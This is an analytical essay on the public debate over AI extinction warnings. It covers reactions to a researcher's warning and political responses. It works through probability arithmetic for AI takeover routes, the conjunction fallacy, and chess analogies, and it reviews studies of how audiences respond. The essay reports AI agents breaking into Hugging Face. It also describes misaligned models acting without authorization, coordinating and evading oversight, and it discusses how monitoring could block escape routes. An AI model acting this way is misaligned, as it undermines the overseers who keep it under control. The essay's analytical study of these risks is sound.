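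Khlaaf and Mitchell are right about who was to blame. But the condition in Mitchell's last point matters a great deal, because an off switch gives little protection until someone knows they need it, and by Pueyo's account, OpenAI and Hugging Face both took days to notice the attack. Negligence is also one way people could lose control of a more capable system, so blaming the company doesn't make the incident reassuring.

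However, the incident was a weak answer to CNN's question. It helps to explain why an AI might get round its makers' controls, but does little to explain how one could defeat humanity, let alone kill everyone. Coxon had used it more sensibly in his original posts, where, according to The Washington Times (2026), he called it a warning shot that had made it more achievable for American companies to agree to slow down.

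### Too vague and too much like science fiction

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thought CNN should have followed up with "so that's it? That's all you've got?" Ball accepted that Coxon was sincere but thought the answer showed no inside knowledge, and said he could have made it up himself.

Others also wanted more detail, but some wanted it about the companies. Forlini complained that the post was vague and offered no proof, such as emails, screenshots, examples of executives ignoring warnings, or projects that a regulator could shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" for much the same reason. These were reasonable requests of someone who accused two companies of recklessness, and a story about killer viruses would not have met them.

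In the Daily Wire's conservative opinion piece *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, the writer asked for the "practical mechanism" by which AI would kill everyone in the world. He or she argued that hacking a website is very different from hacking a nuclear power station, because most critical infrastructure isn't connected to the internet. The difference is real, but systems that are offline can still be attacked. The Stuxnet worm, probably carried in on a memory stick, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was cut off from the internet.

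The same writer found it ridiculous that companies would wipe out their own customers. That objection applies only to deliberate killing, and Coxon and Hubinger were worried about companies losing control of something they had built to make money.

Marcus made the most careful version of the demand. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, and nobody could unplug them, he wrote, somebody would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He had never seen anyone do it with sophistication. The best attempt he knew was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he found its account of how AI might extinguish humanity unconvincing. He also thought that people who warn of extinction know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect predicting one.

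People who do describe a scenario risk being dismissed for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that such arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He also said they helped the leading companies recruit.

Coxon seems to have felt caught between the two. He wrote on X that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." He was admitting that he had explained the danger badly, but he did not withdraw the warning. He also did not withdraw it when he spoke to CNN about present systems, because his post had been about what AI could do by the end of the decade.

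Coxon could have borrowed a scenario from *AI 2027*, which he spoke of admiringly, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). Its worse ending gives a specific mechanism: biological weapons, a chemical trigger, and drones to kill the survivors. Repeating it on CNN would have satisfied the people who wanted detail, but it would also have tied his warning to one plot that its own authors consider unlikely, and viewers would probably have argued about details such as the drones. But he did draw on science fiction. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reports that he told CBS the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, a comparison Yudkowsky and others had spent years rejecting.

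The Associated Press tried to fill the gap itself on 23 September, in the article that carried Guerrero-Saade's remarks. It opened with three ways AI might wipe out humanity: an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war, and the conversion of the Earth into paper clip factories. The reporters called the last a thought experiment, but a reader who met all three in one sentence could easily have mistaken them for predictions of the same kind, and taken the disease less seriously because it was listed with the paper clip factories.

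The details of the list, as ABC News published it, are more sober than its opening:

| Scenario | What the article adds |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards. That could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or broke into it. |
| Engineered disease | RAND pictured people, not an autonomous AI, planning and carrying out the attack. Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with making the chikungunya virus more harmful. |
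| Misalignment | AI models act without authorization, coordinate with one another or evade oversight, without any malice. |

In the RAND researchers' analysis, safeguards currently prevent the first scenario, and humans carry out the second. Only the third has an AI acting for itself, and there the researchers describe how people might lose control but not how they would die, so the article doesn't answer Marcus's question.

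### Where the 10 per cent came from

Ball also said Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that the estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton's own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, but he has told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

A guess of this kind can still be broken into steps. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to each of three steps: a company builds a superintelligence within ten years, it is badly misaligned if so, and it then kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. A critic who accepts the first two numbers but lowers the last to 5 per cent gets 1.25 per cent. Marcus's demand for a mechanism is about the last number. Hubinger's post included no working, so readers could not tell from it which step they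 disagreed with. Ball's complaint is fair to that extent, though people often have to act on rough probabilities for events that have never happened.

Ball (2026) argues in a longer essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that interviewers assume the people who make a technology know best what it will do. Marcus makes a more useful distinction. He thinks Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but much less so to say how a civilization might end. By the same test, Hubinger's most valuable statement was about whether Anthropic has a plan, since few people can know that better than he does. It drew less attention than his percentage.

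### "Hoax" and "Skynet"

Politicians responded to the warning before anyone had explained how AI would kill everyone. According to a count repeated by The Daily Wire, two governors, seven senators and thirteen representatives responded to Coxon's post by calling for AI regulation, and all but three of them were Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators.

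Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reports that on 14 September President Donald Trump called the concerns a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Neither phrase addresses what Hubinger had said about alignment. A conspiracy theory explains why somebody might make a false claim, but the claim has to be shown false first. The Daily Wire had already called the resignation "an op", meant to make Anthropic's product look powerful and bring in rules that would hurt its competitors, though its writer conceded that the concerns deserved to be taken seriously whatever the motive. Marcus, who thinks the warning about extinction is wrong, defended Coxon against what he called lies about Coxon's career. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic too early for his shares to vest, so a higher valuation would not make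 him richer.

Vice-President JD Vance made a longer and better case at the end of the month, after a White House meeting with technology executives. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) quotes him as saying that many Americans hear about AI and think "Oh my God, this is Skynet", with terminators seizing the nuclear weapons and robots killing people. "That's just not gonna happen," he said. He gave no reason, though he could reasonably have cited RAND's point about nuclear safeguards.

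What he said next was an argument, and it went roughly as follows:

1. The real danger is that people build AI tools carelessly and the tools hurt somebody.
2. The clearest harm so far is that the most advanced models help hackers to break into computer systems.
3. The best answer to this is good defence, and the companies exposed to such attacks are well placed to develop it.
4. Developers should take responsibility for their products instead of asking the government to regulate them.
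5. Competition and the existing law on product liability have worked before, so the country should try them first and add to them if they fail.
6. Regulation can make people safer, but only if it is careful and deliberate, and a "massive new regulatory regime" could make things worse.

This policy doesn't depend on the joke about terminators, and it is quite sensible for hacking tools and faulty products. If a careless company's model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the hospital can sue, and the fear of being sued gives other companies a reason to take care.

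The argument is much weaker against the danger that Coxon and Hubinger described. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Competition is an even bigger problem, because Vance recommended it as a safeguard, while Coxon's central complaint was that it drives companies to build something they fear. In the interview excerpt that Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher* transcribes, Coxon says that people at these companies are sincerely "begging to be regulated" and would love an international body to let them go at a reasonable pace. The two men could have had a useful argument about whether competition reduces the danger, a question that doesn't depend on Skynet.

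### What the government did next

Trump soon moved away from the word "hoax". On 4 October, less than three weeks after using it, he announced an AI task force named the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he acknowledged that AI had bad elements that needed careful management.

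By 4 December, the newsletter Transformer had counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law. Ridicule had therefore failed to keep the subject off the agenda, even at the White House. It may have helped to delay binding rules, but either Vance's case for trying liability first or Trump's worry about China could have delayed them without it.

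## When disproving a story disproves the claim behind it

Suppose Jacob Coxon had answered CNN's question by describing an engineered disease, and a virologist had shown the next day that it couldn't spread as he said. How much less people should then worry about AI depends on whether there are other ways to the same outcome, and whether the mistake affects those too.

### Steps and routes

Suppose a takeover story has six steps, and each has a 0.7 chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 0.12. The story probably won't come true, even though each step is more likely than not given the ones before it.

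Suppose an AI that wants to take over can try ten different routes, each with a 0.05 chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.40. If a critic proves that one route is impossible, nine remain, and the chance falls only to about 0.37.

This assumes that the AI wants to take over. If the chance that anyone builds such a misaligned system is only 0.1, the total drops to 0.04. Every route needs this step, so an argument against it counts against all of them.

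| What has to happen (invented numbers) | Chance |
|---|---|
| All six steps of one story | 0.12 |
| At least one of ten routes works | 0.40 |
| At least one works after a critic has ruled out one of the ten | 0.37 |
| Someone builds a misaligned system, and at least one of ten routes works | 0.04 |
| The same, after a critic has halved the chance of a misaligned system | 0.02 |

The routes are probably not independent. Suppose every route works only if nobody notices the AI for a year, which has a 0.1 chance, and each then has an even chance of success. Each route still has a 0.05 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.10 instead of 0.40. Ruling out one route barely changes that chance, while good monitoring could block all ten. With each route at 0.05, the chance that at least one works can range from 0.05, if they all succeed or fail together, to 0.50, if no two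 can both work.

The calculation for the six-step story is valid only because each 0.7 is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If someone had estimated each step without regard to the others, the probability of the whole story could be anything from zero to 0.7.

### Why extra detail is convincing

Few people do such sums when they hear a story, and intuition often suggests the opposite answer. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. Judging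 two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

Experts made this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians about patients in their own field, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

They also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14 per cent on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47 per cent. Adding the invasion made the forecast less likely to come true, but it supplied a cause for the suspension, and the second group's estimate was more than three times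 as high.

*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) repeated the Linda experiment and found that significantly fewer people made the mistake when they had a small incentive to answer correctly. Far fewer made it when they could consult one another. Readers of a takeover story usually have no such incentive, though some argue about it with other people.

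Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, warned his readers about the fallacy. He wrote that futurists could make a forecast sound better by adding details, so people should ask how anyone could know each one. One of his examples was a story about nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an arms agreement. "How do you know it will be China?" he asked.

This is a little awkward for Yudkowsky, who later told the story of the diamondoid bacteria, but he offered it as something a superintelligence could do. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible but object to using them to judge how probable it is.

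Two comments under Yudkowsky's post anticipated much of the later trouble. One reader, Richard, defended detailed stories because they usually mean that "something like this will happen". *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it makes a point about reckless experiments that many people would miss if it were stated abstractly. Richard also warned that some people would mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

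Another reader, Nick Tarleton, suggested that reading about Poland might have reminded those forecasters of a likely cause that the other group had overlooked. Readers can likewise learn of a new route to takeover from a story, but they should then raise their probability of takeover in general at least as much as their probability of the story.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed a second, less-discussed bias. Thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in "many unlikely ways". People may therefore overrate the six-step story and underrate the ten routes, even though the routes together are more than three times as likely in the example above.

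### How to make anything look unlikely

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can overcorrect. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each and arrived at a 2 per cent chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

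*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, uses this case to describe a general mistake. It accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable at the start, but says that anyone Trump had surprised four times should have become much more confident that he would pass the remaining stages. Trump also didn't need all six stages, because he won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a fight at the convention.

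The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this method on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He multiplied five chances:

- people build superintelligent agents (90 per cent);
- ordinary training fails to align them (30 per cent);
- better methods fail too (30 per cent);
- no near miss leads people to shut them down (40 per cent);
- they are able to kill or disempower everyone (80 per cent).

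The result is 2.6 per cent, which he still considered an appalling risk.

A researcher at MIRI replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the list left out routes such as gradual disempowerment and people using an obedient AI to do something terrible. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated misuse separately, at 8 per cent. The researcher also doubted that Bentham's Bulldog had adjusted the later figures enough to account for the failure of the earlier stages.

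If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped, so the better methods are more likely to fail too. If the chance that those methods fail is 60 per cent instead of 30, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down is 60 instead of 40, the total is nearly 8 per cent, three times as high. Neither set of numbers rests on much evidence, but the example shows how much modest changes can affect the total.

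Splitting a forecast into parts can also raise the final probability. The MIRI researcher imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which sounds cautious but implies a 63 per cent chance of extinction over the century. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about lists of routes. Slightly overestimating every item on a long list makes almost anything look likely. Nobody can reliably tell whether a route has a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance, but a hundred independent routes give a total of 63 per cent at the first figure and less than 10 per cent at the second.

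### Hanania and his readers

The political writer Richard Hanania tried both kinds of argument in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, which Marginal Revolution excerpted in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* in February 2023. He argued that extra intelligence soon stops being much use, because most problems are either too easy or too hard for it to matter. To show how hard it would be to conquer the world, he also imagined a paperclip machine working its way up through Californian politics. It starts by using a woman chosen to suit the governor's tastes to manipulate him.

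Readers answered that a machine wouldn't need to control people if it could kill them, and one suggested an engineered disease. Others then argued about whether part of that plan would work. Hanania thought this was beside the point, because the disease was "just one possible way to do it", and only one way had to work. He agreed that the comments had refuted his objection.

He was right to give it up, since he had refuted only a route he had made up himself. But "only one way has to work" is a weaker argument than it sounds. It is equally true when every route has almost no chance, and anyone who loses an argument about one route can always say there are others. It is persuasive only if some of the routes have a reasonable chance and they don't all share a weakness.

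Another essay, Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, used the same arithmetic to argue that catastrophe is unlikely. If ten objections to the argument for catastrophe each have a 20 per cent chance of being correct, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one is correct, and one is enough to defeat the argument. Hanania then listed eight objections with probabilities that he admitted making up, including that alignment is easy (30 per cent) and that AI research stagnates (35 per cent). Together they gave an 88 per cent chance of no catastrophe.

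A reader promptly turned this around. There are many ways AI could kill us, and we are dead if only one of them works.

Both arguments can be valid because they concern different parts of the claim. If AI research stagnates or alignment is easy, none of the routes is available, so these objections apply to a step that every route needs, like the building of a misaligned system in the first example. The reader's argument concerns what happens if the objections all fail. The real problem with Hanania's calculation is that his objections overlap, as he acknowledged. He suspected that one objection was part of another and that two more were nearly the same. Merging each pair raises the chance that every objection fails from 12 to 22 per cent.

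Hanania also argued that anyone with "an elaborate story to tell" has to show that it is plausible. That is fair to ask of people defending the story, but the general claim has fewer parts, and people who make it have to defend only those.

### Losing to a chess program

Some people refuse to name any route to takeover. One of Hanania's readers wrote that nobody can say which moves Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, will make to beat an opponent, but anyone can guess who will win. Yudkowsky had made the same point about the former world champion Garry Kasparov in *Belief in Intelligence*. He and Soares make it about the chess program Stockfish in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They say they would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will win.

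This is a good answer to people who think a forecast without a mechanism is empty, but a weaker reason to stop asking for a mechanism. Hanania replied that people could at least look for the easiest routes to takeover and close them off, which might gain some time.

The comparison also assumes the two sides start with equal forces. The AI safety educator Robert Miles argued that an amateur can't expect to beat a grandmaster, so discussing the details of a fight with a superior AI is pointless. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested this by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. By the usual rating formula, titotal, a reasonable amateur, would win about one normal game in 1.3 million against Stockfish.

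| What Stockfish played without | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|
| A queen | About 90% |
| Two bishops | About 50% |
| A rook | About 2% |

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly estimates that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if the program played without its queen, and concludes that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence."

titotal didn't claim to know what would count as a queen in a real conflict. In chess, both players see the whole board. In the world, the cleverer side can keep secrets, invent things and persuade people to change sides. On the other hand, an AI that people discovered early might face every army on Earth while still depending on humans for electricity. Readers objected that a superintelligence wouldn't let anyone discover it until it was sure to win. It probably wouldn't want to, but whether it could avoid discovery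 depends on how closely people are watching and how capable it is at that stage.

Some games limit how much intelligence can help. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that he is already clever enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat him. Hanania noted that a chess program can practise without limit because its simulation is identical to the real game. A machine trying to take over the world would have to practise on a model that might be wrong.

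People are also confident about Stockfish because it has won so many games, but no superintelligence has ever competed with humanity. Most importantly, everyone knows Stockfish is trying to win. The chess argument assumes an opponent with a conflicting goal, so it can't show that anyone will build such an AI.

### Could anything prove the stories wrong?

Anyone who won't name a route to takeover, or who offers a new one whenever a critic refutes the last, will seem impossible to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, made this accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares in November 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they ask for a theory that also makes predictions about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't insist on seeing the superintelligence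 itself before they believe in the danger.

They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away the evidence. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting, but the book treats friendly behaviour as something training would produce whatever the AI really wanted. By that logic, they say, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They find the method closer to theology than science, with its parables, all-powerful beings and choice between salvation and the end of the world.

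In a passage-by-passage reply to the essay, LessWrong user S.K. said that the book's argument fits into a few sentences without any of the stories. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an "unfortunate quirk" that makes the argument look worse than it is. S.K. also argued that the plots are missing because no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it earlier, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

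The cookies are a poor comparison because colleagues have had many chances to poison one another and almost never do, whereas no AI has yet had a real chance to take over. But Barnett and colleagues have identified a real danger in this way of arguing. If bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence for a theory, good behaviour must count at least slightly against it.

How much good behaviour counts as evidence against misalignment depends on how well a misaligned system could hide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is as likely to be misaligned as not. A misaligned system passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time, and an aligned one 99 per cent. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50 to 49 per cent, while a failure raises it to 83 per cent. If misaligned systems pass only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to 34 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can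 reasonably say that good behaviour is weak evidence, but they would have to say how well they think present systems can hide misalignment, which researchers can test.

The Mechanize essay also partly answers its own charge. It argues that AI won't jump from helpless to all-powerful, and that there will be a stage when AI systems, like Microsoft, are hard to switch off but can't conquer the world. If so, how AI behaves at that stage will be evidence about the theory, though it would come late and people would have to be willing to act on it.

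*AI 2027* made claims about specific dates, and some have already proved wrong. A story that says only that a superintelligence would find a way is much harder to refute, but it also tells readers less. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a LessWrong post whose writer puts the risk at 2 to 20 per cent, similarly criticises the bad arguments as long lists of mostly unsupported claims and the weak ones as little more than the point that powerful systems can be unpredictable.

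### When ridicule is fair

Sometimes a story is the only evidence offered for a claim. People who came to believe in rogue AI because they heard that an Air Force drone had killed its operator lost that reason when Colonel Hamilton withdrew the story, and a critic could fairly mock anyone who kept citing it. They still have whatever reasons they had before they heard the story, and those may justify some worry. The paperclip maximizer was never this kind of evidence, so jokes about paperclips don't weaken the argument it illustrates.

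Mockery of a single plot can also be fair if every known route fails for the same reason. Pinker, whom Hanania quotes at length, argues that faster thinking can't speed up science much because researchers still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Suppose eight of the ten routes in the first example depend on new inventions, and Pinker's point rules them all out. The chance of success then falls from 0.40 to about 0.10, whereas refuting one route lowered it only to 0.37. But the argument doesn't apply to routes that rely on persuasion, hacking or weapons that already exist.

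A story in which everyone dies at once has to explain who would keep the power stations running afterwards, and one that leaves this out deserves some criticism. The Sable story and *AI 2027* both address the problem, which is partly why they contain so many robots.

A mistake in a story can also show that the person telling it has poor judgement. When titotal found that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" came from Yudkowsky himself, people who couldn't check the chemistry had a reason to trust him less on other matters, such as his confident claim that nearly every route ends in extinction. They had no reason to trust Hinton or Russell less, since neither had relied on the bacteria. Anyone who doubts Yudkowsky's chemistry can still work out for themselves why Russell's robot would press the button.

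## What experiments and polls show about how audiences take these stories

Most people come across AI takeover stories in a headline, a film or a short video, and few will ever check the arithmetic behind Russell's coffee robot. Researchers have begun to measure how these stories affect people. A story can get attention, change what people believe, leave them able to state its general point, or win support for a policy, and it can do any of these without the others. For example, someone might remember the paperclip story for years, think the idea absurd, and still want a law requiring AI companies to test their products.

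### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. Some people saw no headlines. The others saw five, with their opening lines, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

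Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | First two studies (February and May 2024) | Third study (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, unclear |
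| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, no effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no effect |

"Clear" here means that the result held up after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses. Only the drop of 0.42 looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

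This is the strongest experiment on the subject, and it counts heavily against the idea that an individual has a fixed supply of worry. Hoes is very unlikely to have wanted to please the people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* records that she called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. But reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage, and the ratings did not force anyone to choose between worries. A parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose between biased software and extinction, even though a voter can worry about both.

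*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that speculation about uncontrollable AI does harm regulation. They base this on a review of 81 academic papers, which is evidence of what scholars write, not of how audiences respond.

### Killer robots and science-fiction fans

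Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested the common belief that science fiction has frightened the public into opposing autonomous weapons, the subject of the film *Slaughterbots*. They published the study in 2018 and summarized it on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

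Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference overall, but with about 500 people in each half, a gap of five percentage points could easily have gone undetected. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been asked about the films. The link with viewing habits might only mean that the kind of person who likes these films also dislikes these weapons. The effect of question order is better evidence that the films themselves influenced the fans' views, because the order was random.

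Carpenter concluded from earlier survey work that people fear autonomous weapons because the weapons are scary, not because of the label "killer robots", although the label does seem to affect media coverage. So the phrase may attract attention without changing opinion. But Michael Horowitz found that support for the weapons rises when people hear that they are necessary (*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016).

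Fiction can also shift attitudes that people don't expect it to. In the three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not lower trust in politics, the effect most people would have expected.

### Warnings in the news

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of the danger, has tested actual news items. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes its first test, by Alexia Georgiadis, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video. They listed the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it, both before and after seeing the item. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Depending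 on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent of participants moved AI up their list or added it.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated this with 350 Americans and seven new items. One was Yudkowsky's *Time* article, which called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development and briefly told the story of proteins ordered by email. It raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item, while another *Time* article on uncontrollable AI raised it by about 4. After reading Yudkowsky's article, 48 per cent of people added AI to the list or moved it up, compared with 52 per cent for an item from *The Economist*.

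Only 50 people saw each item, so that last difference amounts to two people. The Observatory thinks trusted outlets persuade better. Fox News, which its participants trusted less, did worst on this measure, at around 30 per cent. The Observatory may be right, but the items also differed in length, format and argument.

The bigger weakness is that neither test had a control group. Anyone who is asked about extinction, shown an alarming video, and asked again can guess which way the answer is supposed to move. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows why this matters. About 500 Americans each read one of eleven short arguments that AI might threaten humanity, and estimated the probability of disaster before and after. One of the eleven was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music, and participants rated it the third most compelling.

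The arguments in that poll raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest didn't change them. In a small test by Wilson on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79 per cent of people said that three minutes of material had made them more concerned. The poll and the test used different material, but they also asked different questions, and people are far more likely to say that something has affected them than to change a number they gave a few minutes earlier.

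The Observatory has also asked its open question about extinction in repeated surveys, without showing a video. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who named AI among their three causes rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025, and 34 per cent in 2026. With 300 people, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the latest rise is probably real. The survey's author warns that the 34 per cent isn't very meaningful by itself, partly because some participants don't take the questions seriously.

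Answers such as "robots" count as awareness, so someone thinking of Skynet gets the same score as someone who has read Omohundro. The rise in awareness therefore shows that the subject has become more familiar, but not what people think it is.

### More detail, less effect than expected

General research on persuasion gives only modest support to storytellers' assumption that a vivid account will worry people more than a dry one. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled dozens of experiments in 2016 and found that people who had encountered a story moved towards the beliefs it expressed. The correlation was about 0.17, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs.

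The best direct test for AI found a smaller effect. For *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible problems. Half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence was close to a paperclip story, in which a machine told to make as much money as possible takes over every resource on the planet and lets nobody stop it. Averaged over all 16 problems, concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published comparison doesn't report superintelligence separately, so its description might have had a larger or smaller effect than the others.

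Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four, asking them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. One message told a very short story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

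This method ranks messages against one another, so the extinction message could come last and still influence people. It came last overall but fourth of the six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth, but admit they have no direct evidence that either applies to AI. They also cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. If both findings are right, many people worry about this but few would do anything about it.

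A real incident may persuade people when a story doesn't. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but which hardly convinced conservatives at all. For August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

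The participants then brought up *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek* themselves, although the new script had encouraged this with an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. In this case the films did not keep participants from believing in the danger. But the firm changed several things between the rounds, and it did not give the number of participants or the size of the effect in its summary.

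In the July round, people supported six proposed rules, including safety tests and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those rules may not need anyone to believe a takeover story.

### Which dangers people find believable

No poll seems to have asked people directly which route to catastrophe they believe in, or to have compared a sudden takeover with gradual disempowerment while holding everything else equal. The closest thing is Travis M.'s ranking of 16 problems, in which misinformation came first, handing more and more decisions to AI came 7th, just behind slaughterbots, and superintelligence came 13th. That fits the idea that gradual stories are easier to believe. But the item about handing over decisions used examples people already live with, such as YouTube recommendations, so its rank may reflect irritation with YouTube as much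 as fear of disempowerment.

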